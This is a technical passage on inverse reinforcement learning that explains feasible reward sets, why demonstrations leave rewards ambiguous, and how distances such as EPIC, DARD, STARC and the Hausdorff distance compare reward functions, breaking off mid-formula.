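# Distances between sets of reward functions, and what they show about reward ambiguity in learning from demonstrations

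## The set of reward functions that fit a demonstration

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations of an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function down. For example, a person who could not put numbers on good driving can still drive well, and IRL tries to infer those numbers from their driving.

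More than one reward function usually fits a demonstration. A driver who takes the longer road may dislike traffic or like the view, and watching the driver make the same choice again does not show which. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that someone who only wants to imitate the expert can use any reward that helps with the imitation, while someone who wants to know what the expert wants needs the inferred reward to be right.

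Since 2021, some theoretical work has aimed to estimate the feasible reward set, which is the set of all reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour. This work measures the error of an estimate by its distance from the true set, most often the Hausdorff distance. The error falls as data accumulate, but more data of the same kind does not narrow the true set, because even an observer who knew the expert's behaviour exactly could not tell which of these reward functions is the expert's.

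### Decisions, rewards and the inverse problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function r(s, a), and either a horizon or a discount factor. A horizon H ends the process after H steps. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

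The return is the total reward along one run of the process. Three expected returns matter for what follows, all of them relative to a fixed policy. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards when the agent follows the policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), so it measures what the agent gains or loses by deviating once. Q-values and values obey the Bellman equation

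Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the transition probabilities. In the discounted version γ multiplies the last term. In the finite-horizon version rewards and policies may change from step to step; counting the step as part of the state keeps the notation short, and V is zero once the process has ended.

A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state. If an action had a positive advantage in some state, the agent could expect more reward by taking that action there and then returning to the policy.

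Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the inverse problem as extracting the reward function from observed optimal behaviour, given the rest of the MDP. They first characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They then derived three algorithms, two for when the learner knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of observed trajectories. In all three, they encountered degeneracy, their term for the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour.

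Their characterisation covered rewards that depend on the state alone. The current state's reward is then the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels when one compares actions. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition that remains, which is that the expert's action must lead to at least as high an expected next value as any other action. Most of the later theory lets the reward depend on the action as well, which enlarges the set of rewards that fit and makes it easier to write down.

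### The feasible set and its explicit form

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) defines an IRL problem as an MDP without a reward, paired with an expert's policy. A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it, and the feasible reward set contains every such reward. A reward is feasible exactly when no action in any state has a positive advantage over the expert's policy.

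This condition also implies that every action the expert plays has zero advantage. The value V(s) is the average of the Q-values over the actions the expert plays in s, so the advantages of those actions average to zero. If none of them is positive, each must be zero. Actions the expert never plays have an advantage of zero or less.

The explicit form follows in two lines. The definition of advantage gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + advantage, and the Bellman equation gives Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]. Setting the two equal and solving for the reward yields

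r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − c(s, a),

where c(s, a) is zero for actions the expert plays and any non-negative number for actions the expert never plays. The converse holds too. Pick any function V of the state and any non-negative penalties c on the unplayed actions, and the formula returns a feasible reward. Metelli and colleagues proved this for discounted problems, and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carried it over to a finite horizon. (Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the expected next value. The Bellman equation requires a minus, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the lemma with one.)

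The feasible set depends only on which actions the expert takes, not on how often the expert takes them. An expert who takes the left fork 90% of the time and the right fork 10% of the time gives the same feasible set as one who takes each fork half the time, because an optimal agent mixes only between actions that are equally good.

The formula also gives the dimension of the set. Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps, and the expert plays a single action in each state at each step. Then V supplies S × H free numbers and the penalties supply S × H × (A − 1) more. The total is S × H × A, the number of entries in the reward function itself. The feasible set therefore has the same dimension as the whole space of rewards, though it fills only part of it. Its dimension drops only if the expert plays several actions in the same state at the same step.

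Definitions of this set vary somewhat. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli restrict rewards to values between −1 and 1, which loses nothing essential because any reward can be scaled down to fit. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) require only that the expert's expected return from the start equal the best achievable, which leaves out conditions on states the expert never visits. They also define a version for an imperfect expert, whose return falls short of the best by an amount within a known range.

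### Sources of ambiguity

The function V accounts for potential shaping, which changes the reward without changing the optimal policies. The shaping assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state s and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, or γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in the discounted case. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced potential shaping as a way to give a learning agent hints.

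Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, give the example of a bicycle on a short road. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a rider who goes one step forward and one step back nets +1 per loop, so the best plan is to loop forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential Φ that rises by 3 with each state towards the goal, the step back also loses 3. The loop then nets −2, as it did without the bonus, and the best plan is still to ride to the goal. The general proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation. This gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, in which every Q-value and every state value is lower by Φ(s). Advantages are the differences between the two, so they don't change.

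Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant multiplies every advantage by that constant and leaves its sign unchanged. An observer therefore cannot learn the absolute scale of the expert's rewards from an optimal policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any change to the reward beyond scaling and shaping may produce suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the MDP. Their result concerns changes that are safe in every MDP. IRL usually works with one particular MDP and one particular expert, which leaves more ambiguity because the penalties c(s, a) can also vary. A demonstration shows that the action taken was at least as good as the alternatives, but not how much worse the alternatives were. Metelli and colleagues give this as the reason why a reward that fits in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another.

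The zero reward is the extreme case because it makes every policy optimal and so fits every expert. Any reward made of shaping alone, V(s) − E[V(s′)] with no penalties, also fits every expert, since every policy then earns the same expected return from a given starting state. These rewards fit any demonstration equally well, so they don't explain why the expert behaved one way rather than another.

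Stronger assumptions about the expert can exclude some reward functions that fit a demonstration. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses an expert who takes every optimal action with positive probability. Any action this expert never takes must be strictly worse than the optimal ones, by an amount we call its penalty. The zero reward makes every action optimal, so it fits only an expert who takes every action. The demonstration still does not determine the size of each penalty.

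### A three-action example

The smallest case that shows all of this has one state, one step and three actions, a₁, a₂ and a₃. A reward function is then just three numbers (r₁, r₂, r₃). The expert plays a₁. Nothing follows the single step, so the explicit form reduces to r₁ = V, r₂ = V − c₂ and r₃ = V − c₃ with non-negative c₂ and c₃. In other words, the feasible set is

r₁ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≥ r₃.

Shaping here adds the same constant to all three rewards. Subtracting the mean removes that constant, and dividing by the length of the resulting vector (the square root of the sum of squares) removes scaling. The reward function (3, 1, 2) has mean 2, so it becomes (1, −1, 0) after the first step and roughly (0.71, −0.71, 0) after the second. The reward function (5, 1, 3) ends up at the same point because it is twice (3, 1, 2) with 1 subtracted from each entry.

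Vectors of three numbers with mean zero fill a plane, and those of length 1 form a circle in it, so each normalised reward is a direction. The feasible directions form an arc of that circle from (1, 1, −2)/√6, where a₁ ties with a₂, to (1, −2, 1)/√6, where a₁ ties with a₃. The cosine of the angle between the ends is (1 − 2 − 2)/6 = −1/2, so the arc spans 120 degrees. Symmetry gives the same answer, because each of the three actions is best on a third of the circle.

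Constant rewards such as (2, 2, 2) are feasible, but the arc does not include them. Subtracting the mean turns them into the zero vector, which cannot be rescaled to length 1.

After normalising removes differences due to shaping and scaling, the reward functions that fit the demonstration still cover a third of the circle. The width of this arc comes entirely from the ratio of penalty c₂ to penalty c₃, which can be anything from zero to infinity. Seeing the expert play a₁ a thousand more times would not narrow the arc.

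### Choosing one reward or keeping the whole set

For two decades the usual response to this ambiguity was a rule for picking one reward. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies, which they could compute by linear programming. Maximum-margin methods use the same idea. In the three-action example, a rule that maximises the gap between a₁ and its best rival picks the middle of the arc, (2, −1, −1)/√6, which gives a₂ and a₃ the same reward. If the expert's true reward is (10, 9, 0), the chosen reward reproduces the expert's behaviour as long as a₁ is available. If a₁ is removed, the chosen reward gives no reason to prefer a₂ to a₃, although the expert would lose only 1 unit of reward by switching to a₂ and 10 by switching to a₃.

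Maximum-entropy methods change the assumption about the expert instead. They model someone who trades reward against randomness, and so plays every action with some probability and better actions more often. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) gives the full set of rewards that fit such an expert. Without discounting it has the same shape as before,

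r(s, a) = ν(s) − E[ν(s′)] + log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability with which the expert plays a in s, and ν is a value function that also counts the randomness. The free penalty has become −log π(a|s), which one can estimate from behaviour. If the expert in the example plays the three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, then r₁ exceeds r₂ by log 3.5, about 1.25, and exceeds r₃ by log 7, about 1.95. Scaling disappears as well, provided that the observer knows how much weight the expert puts on randomness. Shaping survives. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this invariance for its own formulation, and adds a normalisation to select one reward from those that remain.

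This large gain in precision depends on the assumption that the expert's mistakes follow a particular formula. If the expert plays a₂ twice as often as a₃ out of habit, the method will treat the habit as a preference.

Metelli and colleagues stopped choosing a single reward for a more technical reason. They wanted to know how estimation errors affect the recovered reward, since in practice the learner must estimate both the transition probabilities and the expert's policy from samples. The effect depends on the rule that selects the reward, so an error bound for maximum margin may not hold for maximum entropy. They therefore studied the feasible set itself, and treated an IRL algorithm as a choice function that takes an IRL problem and returns one member of the problem's feasible set. Results about the set can then apply to many selection rules.

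Metelli (2024), in *Recent Advancements in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, says that estimating the whole set of rewards postpones the selection of one and thereby circumvents the ambiguity. This is a real advance for the theory, because estimating the set is a well-posed problem with one right answer, which estimating the reward was not. But "postpones" seems more accurate than "circumvents", because anyone who needs a single reward, for instance to train an agent somewhere new, still has to choose from a set that is as wide as before. Narrowing the set takes a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select which environments to request demonstrations in, because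 each demonstration takes resources to collect.

In 2025, Lazzati and colleagues described the set-based formulation as the most common framework in theoretical work on IRL, while proposing a generalisation of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies it where no demonstrator is optimal. The formulation needs a standard for a good estimate. Metelli and colleagues stated one informally in 2021: every reward function in either the true or the estimated set should have a close counterpart in the other. This informal standard does not specify what makes two reward functions close.

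## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Every distance between sets of reward functions is built on an inner distance, which measures how far apart two single reward functions are, so faults in the inner distance affect the set distance too. An estimate of the feasible set that would work for any purpose can look poor if the inner distance is large between rewards that produce the same behaviour, and a useless estimate can look good if it is small between rewards that produce opposite behaviour.

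Most theory of the feasible set compares either reward values or the returns they lead to. Work on evaluating learned rewards instead removes the differences that cannot affect behaviour, then compares what remains.

### Differences in reward, value and performance

The simplest inner distance is the largest entrywise difference,

d(r, r̂) = max |r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)|,

where r is the true reward, r̂ is the recovered one, and the maximum runs over all states and actions (with the step again part of the state). Metelli and colleagues adopted it in 2023 for rewards between −1 and 1, so no two rewards are more than 2 apart. One can compute it without knowing anything about the environment, but the result has little to do with behaviour. In the three-action example, (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0) are 0.5 apart although they rank the actions identically. The rewards (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51, 0.5)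 are only 0.01 apart, although one favours a₁ and the other a₂.

People often recover a reward in order to train an agent on it, so Metelli and colleagues also consider distances that involve the environment. One is the largest difference in optimal Q-values,

max |Q*(s, a; r) − Q*(s, a; r̂)|,

where Q* is the Q-value of an agent that acts optimally for the reward in question. This takes account of how rewards add up over time. If r̂ is higher than r by 0.1 everywhere and the horizon is 10, the entrywise difference is 0.1, but the Q-values at the first step differ by 1. The distance still counts shaping and scale, however, since both change the Q-values. In fact it ignores nothing, because the Bellman equation recovers the reward from the optimal Q-values once the transition probabilities are known. Two rewards with the same optimal Q-values are therefore identical, and if the Q-values differ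 by at most ε, the rewards differ by at most 2ε.

The other distance is the value lost by optimising the recovered reward. Train an agent until its policy π̂ is optimal under r̂, then judge it by the true reward. In state s it loses

V*(s; r) − V^π̂(s; r),

which is the best achievable value minus the value of π̂, both under r. The distance is this loss in the worst state. If several policies are optimal under r̂, it uses the one that loses most. This choice matters for the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Taking the worst policy puts the zero reward as far from the truth as any reward can be, whereas taking the best would make it a perfect answer to every IRL problem.

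Shaping or rescaling the recovered reward r̂ leaves the value loss unchanged, since the optimal policies stay the same. But the loss depends on r̂ only through its optimal policies. The rewards (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 9) have no value loss between them because a₁ is best under both, although if a₁ becomes unavailable, a₂ is best under the first and a₃ under the second. A small change in r̂ can also make the loss jump. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1, −2) and the recovered one is (1, −2, 1). The agent is then indifferent between a₁ and a₃, and may pick a₃ and lose 3. If the recovered reward for a₃ falls to 0.99, the agent picks a₁ and loses nothing.

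All three distances give full weight to states that an agent almost never reaches. This is reasonable when the learner has a generative model, an oracle that returns a sample for any state and action the learner names. A learner that can only run the process from its start cannot collect much data in rare states. For this setting Metelli and colleagues suggest weighting the differences by visits,

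sup over policies π of E_π |r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)|,

where E_π is the average over the states and actions that π visits. If no policy reaches a state in more than 1% of runs, a difference of 1 in that state adds at most 0.01, and a state that no policy can reach adds nothing. A reward that is accurate by this standard may still be wrong in another environment, where the rare state could be common.

### From an error in the reward to a loss of value

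Metelli and colleagues proved that a small entrywise difference between two rewards limits both the difference in their optimal Q-values and the value loss. If the rewards differ by at most ε in every entry, replacing one with the other changes a policy's value over H steps by at most Hε, because the policy collects at most H rewards. The optimal Q-values therefore also differ by at most Hε. The bound on the value loss is twice as large because, under the recovered reward, the value of the truly best policy may be too low by up to Hε and the value of the agent's policy too high by up to Hε. With a horizon of 10 and an entrywise difference of 0.01, the optimal Q-values are within 0.1 of each other and the agent loses at most 0.2.

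A bound on the error in the Q-values also limits the value loss. An agent that chooses actions using Q-values that are off by ε can lose up to 2ε at each step, which again adds up to 2Hε.

These bounds hold for every pair of rewards, so they extend to sets. An algorithm that estimates the feasible set to within ε in entrywise difference, with some probability, also estimates it to within Hε in Q-values and 2Hε in value loss with the same probability. Metelli and colleagues use this to justify their focus on the entrywise difference. The argument is sound, but a small value loss does not imply a small entrywise difference. Halving a reward causes no value loss, yet the entrywise difference can be as large as 0.5. A learner required to meet the entrywise standard may therefore use data to resolve differences that would never affect an agent.

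The bounds also limit absolute loss, measured in the units of the true reward. An agent trained on (0.5, 0.51, 0.5) when the true reward is (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) loses only 0.01, but that is the most any agent could lose under that reward. Whether 0.01 matters depends on the scale of the expert's reward, which an optimal expert's behaviour does not reveal.

### Metrics, weaker distances and unbounded rewards

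The entrywise difference and the difference in optimal Q-values are metrics. A metric is never negative, is zero only between identical objects, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so going through a third object is never shorter than going directly. The visit-weighted difference is a pseudometric, which follows the same rules except that it can be zero between different objects. Here, it is zero between rewards that differ only in states no policy reaches.

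The value loss is only a premetric, which means it is non-negative and is zero between an object and itself, but need not satisfy the other conditions of a metric. For example, it is not symmetric. If the true reward is (1, −1, 0) and the recovered reward is zero, the agent may pick a₂ and lose 2. If the true reward is zero, no agent can lose anything, so the distance in the opposite direction is zero.

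The triangle inequality also fails. An agent trained on (0, 1, 0) picks a₂, which loses 0.01 under (0.01, 0, 0) and 2 under (1, −1, 0). An agent trained on (0.01, 0, 0) picks a₁, which loses nothing under (1, −1, 0). The value losses from a first reward function to a second and from the second to a third can therefore both be small while the loss from the first to the third is large.

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) use semimetrics, which satisfy every condition for a metric except the triangle inequality. They gave up the triangle inequality to allow rewards of any size. Without a bound on rewards, the feasible set contains every positive multiple of each of its members. If a reward in the true set is 0.1 away from the nearest reward in the estimated set, then 1,000 times that reward is 100 away. The worst-case distance over the whole set is therefore either zero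 or infinite, so it cannot measure progress.

To fix this, Lazzati and colleagues take the largest entrywise difference at each step, add these up over the steps, and divide by the largest absolute entry in either reward. The result lies between 0 and 2H. With one step and two actions, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the maximum distance of 2, yet each is 0.5 from (2, 0), so the triangle inequality fails. They prove a relaxed version of it. They also show that the value loss, divided by the same largest entry, is at most twice the distance. For data from a fixed dataset, they define a second semimetric that weights differences by how often the data cover them.

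Dividing by size keeps the distances finite but does not make them independent of scale. With one step, for example, a reward and its double are 0.5 apart. Shaping also still affects the distances.

### EPIC: comparing rewards after removing shaping and scale

The usual way to test a learned reward is to train an agent on it and measure the agent's return under the true reward. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training rather than the reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two rewards without training a policy. EPIC applies to discounted processes and allows rewards R(s, a, s′) that depend on the next state.

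EPIC starts by canonicalising each reward, which means replacing it with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping. The representative is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters stand for random states and actions, which EPIC draws independently from distributions the user chooses. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and the other terms in the formula cancel this addition. Shaping changes the average reward for leaving s by −Φ(s) plus a constant, and the average for leaving s′ by −Φ(s′) plus the same constant. Subtracting the average for s cancels Φ(s), adding γ times the average for s′ cancels Φ(s′), and the last term cancels the remaining constants.

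EPIC then normalises and compares in a single step by taking the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, over random transitions. Correlation does not depend on positive scaling. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, show that one gets the same number by scaling both canonical rewards to length 1 and taking half the straight-line distance between them.

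With one state and one step, canonicalising a reward just means subtracting its mean. The two ends of the 120-degree arc of feasible rewards are (1, 1, −2) and (1, −2, 1). Both already have mean zero, so their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them, −0.5. Their EPIC-style distance is √(1.5/2), or about 0.87. The maximum is 1, the distance between a reward and its negative, so two rewards can fit the same demonstration perfectly and still be nearly as far apart as possible.

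EPIC is even simpler when the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. The canonical form then differs from the raw reward only by a constant, which does not affect correlation, so the EPIC distance depends only on the correlation between the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards of this kind from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, with a true reward that is high at a goal and low elsewhere. The choice of states still affects the distance, and the paper samples them uniformly in toy environments but takes them from a trained expert's behaviour for a simulated humanoid.

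Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC is a pseudometric and is zero between rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling. They also proved that it bounds regret, the return lost by following a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. The bound holds even under different transition dynamics, so it still applies when a reward is used in a new environment. In their experiments, the distance from a learned reward to the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in unseen environments.

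### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC avoids depending on the environment by drawing S and S′ independently, so it averages over transitions that may never occur, such as a car jumping from one end of a road to the other in a single step. A hand-written reward function may give sensible values for such transitions, but Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards are inaccurate for them because they lie outside the training distribution.

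Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the next states from the real transition probabilities instead. The canonical reward becomes

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a possible successor of s and S″ a possible successor of s′. The comparison by correlation stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues object that this removes only some of the impossible transitions. The last term uses the reward for moving from S′ to S″, but S″ follows s′, not S′, so that move may be impossible. Their counterexample has three states in a cycle, and every action leads to the next state. Two reward functions are zero on all possible transitions. On the impossible ones, the first gives 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, and the second gives the reverse. Every policy gets zero reward under both functions, so both rank all policies equally, yet the DARD distance between them is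 positive. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no regret bound for DARD.

### STARC and its two-sided bound

Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), which remove one more difference that cannot affect behaviour in a given environment. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails, so replacing one with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. EPIC cannot remove it, because doing so requires the transition probabilities, which EPIC does not use.

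To canonicalise a reward, one can pick any fixed reference policy π and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the value of π under R and S′ follows the true transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues call this function Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). By the Bellman equation, R plus the discounted next value averages to the Q-value, so VAL simply replaces each reward with the advantages of the reference policy. The averaging removes redistribution, and shaping does not change advantages. In the three-action example with a uniformly random reference policy, V is the mean of the three rewards, which gives the same result as subtracting the mean.

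VAL also connects STARC to the explicit form of the feasible set. If the reference policy is the expert's own, the canonical version of a feasible reward is the negative of the penalties, and the free function V in the explicit form cancels.

The next step divides the canonical reward by its size, which can be any norm, such as the sum of absolute entries (L₁), the square root of the sum of squares (L₂) or the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. A reward that is zero after canonicalising stays at zero. The last step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, using any norm or a distance that stays within constant factors of a norm, such as the angle between them.

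The main theorems relate STARC distances to regret in both directions. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose that someone trains on R₂ and moves from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. If R₁ is the true reward, the loss satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where max J₁ and min J₁ are the best and worst achievable returns under R₁, and U is a constant. There is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such move loses L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂) or more. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret relative to what is at stake. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

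This works because the return is a linear function of how often a policy makes each transition, so each reward defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. Worst-case regret grows with the angle between the two rewards' directions, and every STARC distance measures this angle up to constant factors.

This notion of regret covers any improvement under R₂, not only the final optimum, so it is stricter and more stable than the value loss. With R₁ = (1, 1, −2) and R₂ = (1, −2, 1) again, moving from a₂ to a₃ is an improvement under R₂ but loses 3 under R₁, which is the whole range of R₁. Lowering the last entry of R₂ to 0.99 makes a₁ the only optimal action and removes the value loss, but moving from a₂ to a₃ is still an improvement under R₂ and still loses 3 under R₁.

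Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's regret bound measures losses on the wrong scale. They generalise the bound to any pair of policies, but it multiplies the EPIC distance by the size of R₁ instead of the range of achievable returns. Two rewards may share large entries that don't affect the return, because the transitions never occur or the entries cancel out in expectation, and disagree on the small entries that determine it. Their correlation is then close to 1 and their EPIC distance close to 0, although an agent trained on one may do as badly as possible under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any environment, no constant U makes the relative bound hold for EPIC. EPIC also lacks the lower bound because it can assign a positive distance to rewards that differ only by redistribution.

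This objection is convincing if the environment is known. Skalse and colleagues add that one can use the transition probabilities of whatever environment the reward is meant for, but IRL is often used to recover a reward for an environment that is not yet known. In the coin example, the STARC distance is zero while the coin is fair. If the new environment has a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the reward of 2 for heads is worth 1.8 on average and the constant reward is still worth 1. The EPIC distance is positive even while the coin is fair, which is useful when the reward may be used in a new environment.

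More than one distance can satisfy the two-sided bound. Skalse and colleagues prove that any pseudometric with both bounds equals a STARC distance up to constant factors, and conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. These factors depend on the environment and the chosen norms, so a distance of 0.1 does not translate directly into a percentage of lost return.

### How well the distances predict regret

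Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics, formed by combining different ways to canonicalise, normalise and compare rewards. They generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, drew 49,152 pairs of random rewards, and measured how closely each distance correlated with regret. With L₂ norms throughout, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. Eight of the ten best distances used VAL. With the norms held fixed, VAL gave a higher correlation than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 comparisons.

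The choice of norm also mattered. Using L₁ instead of L₂ raised STARC's correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. Pairing EPIC's canonical form with a maximum norm for the distance and a weighted maximum norm for the scaling reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. The constant factors the theory does not specify can therefore make a large difference in practice, at least outside the STARC family.

The experiment supports STARC but is less informative about EPIC and DARD. It measures regret only for optimal policies, and in the same environment used to compute the distance, so it does not test EPIC's bound for new environments. DARD addresses the unreliability of learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, but the experiment does not test this because its rewards are random functions with a definite value on every transition. DARD's lead of 0.004 over EPIC is therefore little evidence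 of how useful it is for learned rewards.

In a second experiment, Skalse and colleagues used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with an 11-dimensional state. The STARC distance can't be calculated exactly there, so they estimated it from samples, using VAL with a uniformly random policy and L₂ norms. With these choices, opposite rewards should be 2 apart and unrelated ones about 1.41. The researchers compared the true reward, which depends on the distance to a target, with four alternatives.

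| Alternative reward | Expected relation to the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | Equivalent | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | Similar | 1.26 |
| Random reward | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | Opposite | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their magnitudes are wrong. The shaped reward should have a distance of exactly 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the excess to noise, since the estimate sums absolute errors, which cannot cancel. That explains estimates that are too high, but the estimate for the negative reward is too low. Unrelated noise in the two canonical rewards would explain both errors, because it would pull any pair towards a right angle, where the distance is 1.41. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but a regret bound calculated from 0.90 would be meaningless for a reward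 that is equivalent to the true one.

Even without sampling noise, removing scale makes a distance sensitive to small errors when the choice of policy barely affects return. The rewards (0.51, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51, 0.5) differ by at most 0.01 in any entry. After subtracting the mean and scaling to length 1, their correlation is −0.5, and the EPIC-style distance is again 0.87. The zero reward has no direction, so STARC leaves it at the origin. With L₂ norms, it is therefore at distance 1 from every reward that ranks some policies above others, however small that reward's entries are. Every feasible set contains the zero reward and rewards arbitrarily close to it, and for these nearby rewards a tiny error in one entry can change which action is best.

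## From single rewards to sets: the Hausdorff distance and its alternatives

The true and estimated feasible sets each contain infinitely many reward functions, so defining a distance between the sets requires both an inner distance between individual rewards and a rule for which pairs of rewards to compare. For the same two sets, one rule can give a distance of zero while another gives nearly the maximum.

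### Missed rewards and spurious rewards

Write R for the true feasible set and R̂ for the estimate. To compute the Hausdorff distance, take each reward in the true set, find the closest reward in the estimate, and note how far apart they are. The largest of these distances measures missed rewards, which are true rewards with nothing similar in the estimate. Then go in the other direction, from each estimated reward to the closest true one. The largest of those distances measures spurious rewards, which are estimated rewards unlike any true one. In symbols, with d as the inner distance,

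missed side = sup over r in R of ( inf over r̂ in R̂ of d(r, r̂) ),

spurious side = sup over r̂ in R̂ of ( inf over r in R of d(r, r̂) ),

where sup and inf stand for the largest and smallest value. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two sides.

Lindner and colleagues compare the two requirements to recall and precision, the standard measures of whether a search finds everything relevant and nothing else. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. Metelli and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a learner could avoid missing any rewards by returning the set of all reward functions. It could avoid spurious rewards by returning only the zero reward, which fits every expert.

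In 2023, Metelli and colleagues used the Hausdorff distance to define a PAC guarantee, under which the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They allow any ε below 2, the largest possible entrywise difference between two rewards with entries between −1 and 1. But when the inner distance is the entrywise difference, two feasible sets are at most 1 apart, because both contain the zero reward and every reward is within 1 of it. An estimate that contains only the zero reward has this maximum error of 1.

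Many properties of the Hausdorff distance depend on the inner distance. If the inner distance is a metric, so is the Hausdorff distance between closed and bounded sets, and it is zero only when the sets are identical. If the inner distance is not symmetric, the order of its arguments matters. Metelli and colleagues put the true reward first in both terms, so when d is the value loss, the agent is always evaluated under the true reward.

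### Mistakes about what the expert does

The three-action example shows how the two sides of the Hausdorff distance are sensitive to different mistakes. When the expert plays a₁, the feasible directions (constant rewards aside) form the 120-degree arc from (1, 1, −2) to (1, −2, 1). The EPIC-style distance between two directions separated by an angle θ is sin(θ/2), which is 0.87 for the ends of this arc and 1 for opposite directions.

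If the learner wrongly believes that the expert also plays a₂, it infers that the two actions are equally good, and its estimate shrinks to the single direction (1, 1, −2). This direction belongs to the true arc, so the spurious side is 0. The true reward farthest from it is (1, −2, 1), at the other end of the arc, so the missed side is 0.87.

Now suppose the expert plays both actions but the learner has seen only a₁. The estimate then covers the whole arc while the true set is a single direction, so the missed side is 0 and the spurious side is 0.87.

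Metelli and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. Take a true reward built from a value function V and penalties c, and insert the same V and c into the explicit form for the estimated problem. The result is a reward in the estimated set that differs from the true one in each entry by at most

c(s, a) × [1 if the learner wrongly believes that the expert plays a, otherwise 0] + γ |E[V(s′)] − Ê[V(s′)]|,

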